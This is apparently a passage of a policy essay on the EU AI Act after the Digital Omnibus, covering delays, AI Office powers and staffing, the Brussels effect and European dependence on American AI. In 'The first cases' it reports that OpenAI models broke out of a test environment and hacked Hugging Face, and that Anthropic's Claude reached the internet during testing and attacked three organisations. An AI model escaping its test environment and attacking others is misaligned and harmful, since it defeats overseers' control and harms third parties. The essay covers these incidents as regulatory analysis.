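Nine months later the Commission proposed changing the text of the Act after all, in the Digital Omnibus. Mügge appears to have published nothing on this proposal, so we can only compare it with what he and Saari wrote beforehand.

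The official reason for the delay fits their argument about resources well. In *Ireland's digital moment*, Parliament's co-rapporteur McNamara (2026) explained that the technical standards for high-risk systems would not be ready by August 2026 and that the member states were unprepared. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for Parliament, also noted delays in designating national authorities. The duties for exam-grading software now start in December 2027, so schools can use it in the summer 2027 exams before its maker has to meet those duties.

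Late standards explain only part of the package. The Commission proposed it without an impact assessment, and the economist Mariniello, in *The EU's digital deregulation push*, argues that its whole strategy rests on the aim of catching up with the United States. In spring 2026, talks between Parliament and the national governments broke down over industrial AI. The centre-right in Parliament, backed by Germany, wanted machinery and medical devices to follow their own sector laws instead of the AI Act, the Future of Life Institute reported. The final compromise largely exempted machinery for the sake of competitiveness, although delays had prompted the package.

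More than 120 civil society groups called the Digital Omnibus "the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history", according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic*. Much of their complaint was about proposed changes to privacy law in the wider package. The description is too strong for the AI Act, because most of the high-risk duties remain and will apply from a later date. It would be more convincing if those duties were postponed again.

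The same amendment also added a ban, which is unexpected given Mügge and Saari's account of a waning appetite for regulation. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI tools that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. McNamara calls the ban on "nudification" tools the part he is proudest of. The ban also fits what Mügge said in March 2025, since it protects identifiable victims from a harm that each can prove.

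### Powers and staff

The Omnibus left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models intact. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). In the year before that, developers already had duties, but the Commission could not yet punish breaches. The Office held what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers during that year.

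The cooperative tone of Virkkunen's "help and support" has lasted. In July 2026 an official told Soares that the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Most leading developers have signed the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, though Meta has refused. However, officials can now back up a request with a fine.

The AI Office was short of staff when Mügge and Saari wrote. In May 2024 the Commission had announced that the Office would start work with more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The German parliamentarian Axel Voss said that by early 2025 it had only about 85, of whom around 30 worked on implementing the Act. He called the Office "massively understaffed" and wanted more than 200 people working on the rules.

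Soares reports that the Office had 145 staff by July 2026, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

Seventy-two people are not many, but only a few companies develop the most capable models, so the Office can concentrate on them. It may be harder for the Office to find people with the right expertise than to get posts for them. Lawfare notes that very few independent evaluators are qualified to test such models.

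The national authorities, which will check software for grading exams and hiring, are in a worse position. In late July 2026 the European Commission was still reminding member states that enforcement depends on designating these authorities properly and giving them enough resources. Mügge and Saari's argument about resources is therefore strongest for the part of the Act that protects pupils and job applicants.

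### The first cases

The first big test of the new powers came from an accident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of their models. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. Virkkunen, who in early 2025 had spoken of helping companies, announced the requests herself.

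Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

These steps are hard to reconcile with a simple retreat. Mügge and Saari's three forces leave out public alarm after a visible incident, which can push officials to act even when they are short of staff and under pressure from Washington. The choice of case also recalls Mügge's earlier work on securitisation. The Commission is applying its systemic-risk rules first to hacking and loss of control, where security is at stake, rather than to the slower effects on schools and public debate.

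The Commission may still find that the Act does not cover these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that it applies. Stanciuc reports the opposing view, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. In an article summarised by the Future of Life Institute, Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain argued in spring 2026 that the duties on systemic risk cover a model's whole life, including pre-training, the first phase of its training.

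Whether the exemption applies may depend largely on whether the models involved were already on sale in the EU or planned for sale there. If it applies, the AI Office could fine a developer for poor safeguards in a finished product but not for an escape during testing, when the developer may know least about what its model can do.

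## How far EU rules can work and spread beyond Europe

The AI Office can question OpenAI and Anthropic because both companies sell in Europe. But many other European rules achieve their purpose only if governments elsewhere act too. Scholars call this regulatory interdependence.

### When a European rule needs help from abroad

In his January 2022 essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, Mügge writes that regulatory interdependence arises when one jurisdiction's rules affect those of another, especially by making them less effective. Two countries may share an aim but write incompatible rules, so a product approved in one does not work in the other. A country with stricter rules may impose costs on its own companies that foreign rivals avoid. Harm can also cross borders without trade in products, as when lax logging rules abroad speed up rainforest loss.

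Mügge uses self-driving cars as an example of low interdependence. A car can endanger people in Europe only if it is on the road there, so European authorities can test it first, and its maker can adapt it cheaply to local rules. The EU could therefore set its own safety standards whatever others do. In practice, it has chosen to base many of its vehicle rules on regulations that governments negotiate at the United Nations in Geneva.

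EU rules can do least about autonomous weapons. No European law can stop a foreign army from using them, and in his 2021 essay Mügge called the EU "entirely dependent on cooperation with other major powers" in this field.

Mügge asks whether European clients could escape the rules by using an American service to sort CVs, a case that falls between the two. If a Dutch retailer buys such a service from a company in Texas, the Act covers that company as a foreign provider. Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, the company must appoint a representative there, who keeps the technical documents and answers to the authorities. The retailer also has duties, and Dutch inspectors can visit it.

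On paper, the client cannot avoid the Act by buying an American system. Catching a violation is harder, because a rejected applicant sees only the rejection, while the training data and the engineers who could explain it are in Texas. The representative can hand over the company's file but may be unable to tell whether it is accurate. The Act probably does not apply if the Texan company ranks European applicants for jobs in Texas, because the employer uses the rankings there.

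Mügge's other example was AI trained on data that companies had gathered unethically from people abroad. In his 2022 interview with AIhub, he imagined a Chinese system that detects cancer early and a hospital that wants to know how the developer obtained the patients' data. The Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to examine where its training data came from and why any personal data in it was originally collected, but it does not require Chinese clinics to have followed European standards of consent. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), generally does not protect patients in China whose records a Chinese company collects there. European inspectors also cannot easily check what happened in a Chinese clinic.

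Mügge lists strict consent rules for medical data among those with a high economic cost, because AI products trade freely. A foreign developer can train a system on records that a European competitor may not use, then sell it in Europe. His worry about foreign data still applies under the final Act, much more than his worry about CV-sorting.

### Choosing partners case by case

Mügge rejects any single foreign policy for AI because interdependence varies so much. He asks how much foreign cooperation a rule needs to work, and how much the EU loses economically by being stricter than others. If both amounts are small, the EU can act alone. Otherwise it has reason to look for shared rules.

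Mügge most favors global standards where they fit European aims. If governments cannot agree on them, the EU can work with a smaller group, as it did with the United States in the Trade and Technology Council, launched in 2021. It can also use mutual recognition, under which each side accepts products that meet the other's different but equally strict rules. Private industry standards are another option, though companies may write them to suit themselves. If none of these serves its aims, the EU should go ahead alone, as it did with the GDPR.

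Mügge illustrates the approach with scoring software. Europe and the United States might agree on safeguards for ranking university applicants but not loan applicants. They could then open their markets to each other's admissions software while keeping barriers for credit-scoring software.

This is good advice as long as the issues stay separate, but two developments have since tied them together. A single general-purpose model can now rank students and assess borrowers, so a dispute about the model affects both markets. Governments also link unrelated issues when they bargain. In February 2025, Mügge and Saari pointed to a White House push to penalise foreign governments that tax or fine American technology companies. If a fine on a chatbot developer can lead to a tariff on European cars, the EU has to consider its car exports when it sets chatbot policy.

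Smaller countries have even fewer choices. In 2022 Mügge thought they might form a coalition around the EU, or gain some leverage from being courted by several powers. In his 2024 handbook chapter he is more pessimistic, arguing that most jurisdictions end up as "rule takers" in AI despite their formal authority to legislate. A small state may pass a strict law on chatbots, but if its market is not worth a special version, companies will offer it the standard product or none.

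### How security can override other aims

In *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation*, Mügge describes securitisation as another force that ties separate issues together. He uses the word loosely to mean that people come to see and govern something as a security matter, ahead of concerns such as privacy or profit. He holds that no technology is inherently a security matter, so people have to argue for treating it as one.

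That argument is easy to make about AI, because the same object-recognition software can be used in a warehouse and in a drone. Nuclear power also has civilian and military uses, but the two main ones have stayed the same for decades. AI's uses keep multiplying, and nobody can say with confidence which future ones will matter to an army. Because the line between civilian and military uses is so unclear, Mügge expects a logic of "in case of doubt, securitize" to bring ordinary products into security policy.

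Treating AI as a security matter also changes foreign policy. Both sides can gain from common trade rules, but in security a government also asks whether a rival gains more, so it shares technology reluctantly and prefers to cooperate with allies. Americans were already proposing an alliance against China. Such a transatlantic alliance would mean a common regulatory space, and Mügge thought it would "smother" a distinctly European approach. The EU's large market would count for less, and military and cyber capabilities for more. NATO would gain influence over questions that the Commission had handled largely by itself.

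Mügge presented this as a possible outcome of a dispute that was still undecided. The dispute was over police use of facial recognition within the EU and, abroad, the influence of an alliance with the United States. He thought that influence was bringing security concerns into the Act, even though the Commission had left military AI out of its draft.

The final Act widened that exclusion. The 2021 draft exempted systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes, and the adopted text adds defence and national security, whether a public body or a private contractor does the work. The word "exclusively" still limits the exemption, so if a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and to a police force, the Act applies to the police version.

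In June 2023, Parliament voted for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places. The final Act bans it only for law enforcement, with exceptions. Police may scan a crowd for missing people or for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. The last exception covers a shorter list of crimes than in the draft, and the maximum sentence must be at least four years instead of three. A judge or an independent authority has to approve the use, although in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. Each country must also pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. The Act classes searching recorded footage as a high-risk use, with lighter limits.

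Governments got their way on the principle of policing, though Parliament secured some conditions. The wider national security exclusion is weaker evidence of securitisation than it looks, because the EU treaties already leave national security to the member states. It also keeps armies outside the Act and does not bring military aims into the rules for software used in hiring. But the exclusion leaves a gap in oversight, and Csernatoni wants the EU to regulate AI that has both civilian and military uses.

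The transatlantic alliance has not adopted the EU's approach either. The EU passed its own law, and by 2025 the American government was more often attacking European rules than inviting Europe to write common ones. In June 2026 it restricted AI on security grounds, but it distinguished between Americans and foreigners, and treated citizens of allied states as foreigners. Mügge had expected security policy to follow existing alliances. He was right that security would matter more, but in this case he was too optimistic about how the United States would treat its allies.

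### Will others adopt the EU's rules?

The EU's main hope of overcoming interdependence is that others will adopt its rules without any agreement. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect. Companies may follow EU rules worldwide because selling one product everywhere can be cheaper than making a separate one for Europe. Governments may also copy EU law, sometimes because companies already bearing its costs want their local competitors to bear them too.

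Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, warns against confusing either route with the Act's legal reach outside the EU. The Texan company is obeying a law that applies to it when it follows the Act for its Dutch client. A Brussels effect would occur if the company also gave job applicants in Ohio the same protection.

Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation*, lists five conditions for the effect. They give different results for hiring software and for the most capable general-purpose models:

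| Condition | Hiring software | Most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| A market too attractive to give up | Met for large international sellers | Largely met |
| Authorities able to design and enforce the rules | Doubtful, since many national authorities are unprepared | Partly met by a small specialist office |
| Rules stricter than elsewhere | Met on paper, but the duties start in December 2027 | Largely met |
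| Demand that does not move away to escape the rules | Largely met, because employers need staff in Europe | Largely met for users in Europe |
| A product that is costly to split by market | Weak, because a seller can offer a European version | Strong for training, weak for features and access |

Mügge discussed the same mechanism in 2022, calling it market power. He thought it worked well when foreign firms wanted to enter the market and authorities could easily monitor compliance. Monitoring is a problem for AI, as the cancer-detection example shows. His later doubts were political. He and Saari recalled that the EU had boasted of being a regulatory superpower only eleven months before its retreat in early 2025. They wrote that its regulatory autonomy "would be exposed as a mirage" if it gave in to American pressure.

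Before ChatGPT appeared, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected companies to spread EU rules mainly through the high-risk systems of large American technology firms. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, is more sceptical, chiefly because AI products are easy to split between markets. A social network gains from having all its users in one place, but a hospital can replace one AI model with another without losing much. Carmakers and app developers already adapt their products to different countries. Crum expects the AI market to stay more fragmented than the market for online platforms, leaving fewer very large companies to spread European rules worldwide.

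Crum proposes "experimentalist governance" as a better description. In this theory, several governments face the same problem, but none knows the best solution or can dictate to the others. They try different rules, watch the results and copy what works. Crum finds that the Act fits this model because it fixes procedures more than outcomes. It leaves technical standards for later, and because it splits supervision between national authorities and the AI Office, it may show which kind works better. He thinks other countries might copy the outright bans, which are clear, but have little reason to copy the whole Act.

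Crum's argument is strong for AI built into particular products but weaker for the most advanced models, which still come from a handful of companies. Training a separate model for Europe would be extremely expensive, and if a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities to satisfy the AI Office, the results are equally valid for the same model outside Europe. But companies can easily vary labels and filters by country and choose where to offer the model, so any Brussels effect is more likely in testing and training than in what users see.

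Crum summarises a different objection from Marco Almada and Anca Radu. They accept that the Act may become a global standard, but they think product safety methods are too limited to protect fundamental rights. A country that copied the Act would also adopt this weakness, and could come to believe that software with the right paperwork respects people's rights.

This would be a particular loss for countries whose constitutions allow something better. The EU wrote a product law partly because its treaties give it broad powers over the internal market but only limited ones over fundamental rights. Brazil's parliament has no such constraint. According to Almada, the Brazilian bill before legislators in early 2025 borrowed from the EU's framework but strengthened the protection of rights. If Brazil keeps those stronger protections, it will avoid the danger that Almada and Radu describe.

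There is little evidence that countries elsewhere have copied the Act. Almada notes that China has largely taken its own approach, while South Korea's law and Japan's bill avoided the Act's stricter requirements. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* attributes this partly to the Act's complexity, citing Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin, who describes a "patchwork" of safety audits, rights tests and voluntary codes that foreign regulators would struggle to reproduce.

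Defenders of the Brussels effect have some evidence too. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* argued in January 2025 that the effect's main causes were largely intact: Europe is the largest importer of digital services, its markets are fairly open, and no rival global standard exists. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, reports that in a Thomson Reuters Foundation sample of almost 3,000 companies, nearly half of those that cite the Act in their public disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. More of these are in the United States than in any other country.

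Those figures show that foreign companies are taking notice, but they are not evidence of a Brussels effect, because a company that sells in Europe has good reason to mention a European law in its disclosures even if it changes nothing at home. The article concedes that "influence is not the same as impact". Better evidence would be an American employer that received the same bias checks as a Dutch one.

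American state laws need the same caution. According to Almada, some American lawyers described the AI law Colorado adopted in 2024 as influenced by the EU. Its original text closely resembled the EU's act in dividing duties between developers and deployers of high-risk systems. California's law on the most advanced models, in force since January 2026, also resembles the EU's rules in requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but both may have borrowed from the same American sources. California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is ten times the EU's and matches the figure in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which came before the EU's deal. Several leading developers had also published safety frameworks before the EU's code of practice existed. Shared borrowing of this kind would be closer to Crum's account of mutual learning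 than to the Brussels effect.

### Dependence on American technology

The Brussels effect depends on foreign companies wanting to sell in Europe and being free to do so. The US government could take that freedom away, as Mügge and Saari warned with their example of extortion through Windows updates.

CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* describes similar threats. The United States could tell cloud companies to cut off Denmark in a confrontation over Greenland, or use sanctions and export rules to force the Netherlands to stop selling chipmaking tools to China. Such threats would also hurt American business, because European customers might leave. Microsoft tried to reassure them in April 2025 by promising to keep backup data in Switzerland and to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud services. But a hospital that lost access to its patient records could not wait for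 a court to rule.

Max von Thun's *Europe is starting to break up with US big tech* describes how the Trump administration imposed sanctions in 2025 on Beti Hohler, a Slovenian judge at the International Criminal Court. Like millions of Europeans, she relied on American companies for everyday shopping and payments. Because the sanctions punished a judge for her official work, her case is closer to extortion than anything that has yet happened to AI models.

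The American order of June 2026 restricting foreign users of Anthropic's models tested Europe's dependence on American AI. Sevenard and Cook (2026) report in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* that the government cited national security and that the order affected even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions within weeks, after Anthropic worked to address the government's concerns.

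Parliament's internal market committee questioned Anthropic on 14 July. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that the committee had asked for the company's head of public policy, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. The Dutch member Dirk Gotink said the episode showed that the transatlantic partnership was less solid than Europeans had expected. Kim van Sparrentak, another Dutch member, asked how Anthropic would ensure that nobody turned its model into a weapon "for geopolitical gain". Greenberg replied that the company would work with the American government on a framework that gave customers and other governments more predictability.

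His answer showed that Anthropic could promise to cooperate but not to provide access, because that decision belonged to the US government. The AI Act does not help the EU here, because it can keep unsafe models off the European market but cannot make a foreign company supply safe ones.

The episode supports Mügge and Saari's warning because the order showed that the United States can cut off access suddenly and without European consent. It was not extortion, since neither the hearing nor the reports of the order mention any demand on Europe. The US government gave security reasons and dropped the restrictions once the company had responded. But a future US government could use the same power to bargain over a fine or a tariff.

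In its action plan of 7 July, which Sevenard and Cook quote, the Commission promises contingency measures in case a provider or a foreign authority withdraws access to a model. The Commission also says that Europe needs its own advanced models, that these would cost hundreds of billions of euros, and that public money can cover only part of this.

Mügge had described the difficulty in a 2025 lecture. CEMES's event announcement, *EU AI-policy*, summarises his argument that European politicians see reliance on American AI as a weakness, yet European firms still need American hardware and funding to progress. Cutting those ties too early would weaken the companies that are supposed to replace them, but while the ties remain, Europe needs enough capacity of its own to keep hospitals and public services running through a sudden cutoff. Mügge also asked in the lecture whether the argument over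 sovereignty and alliance had displaced a public debate about what kind of AI Europeans want.
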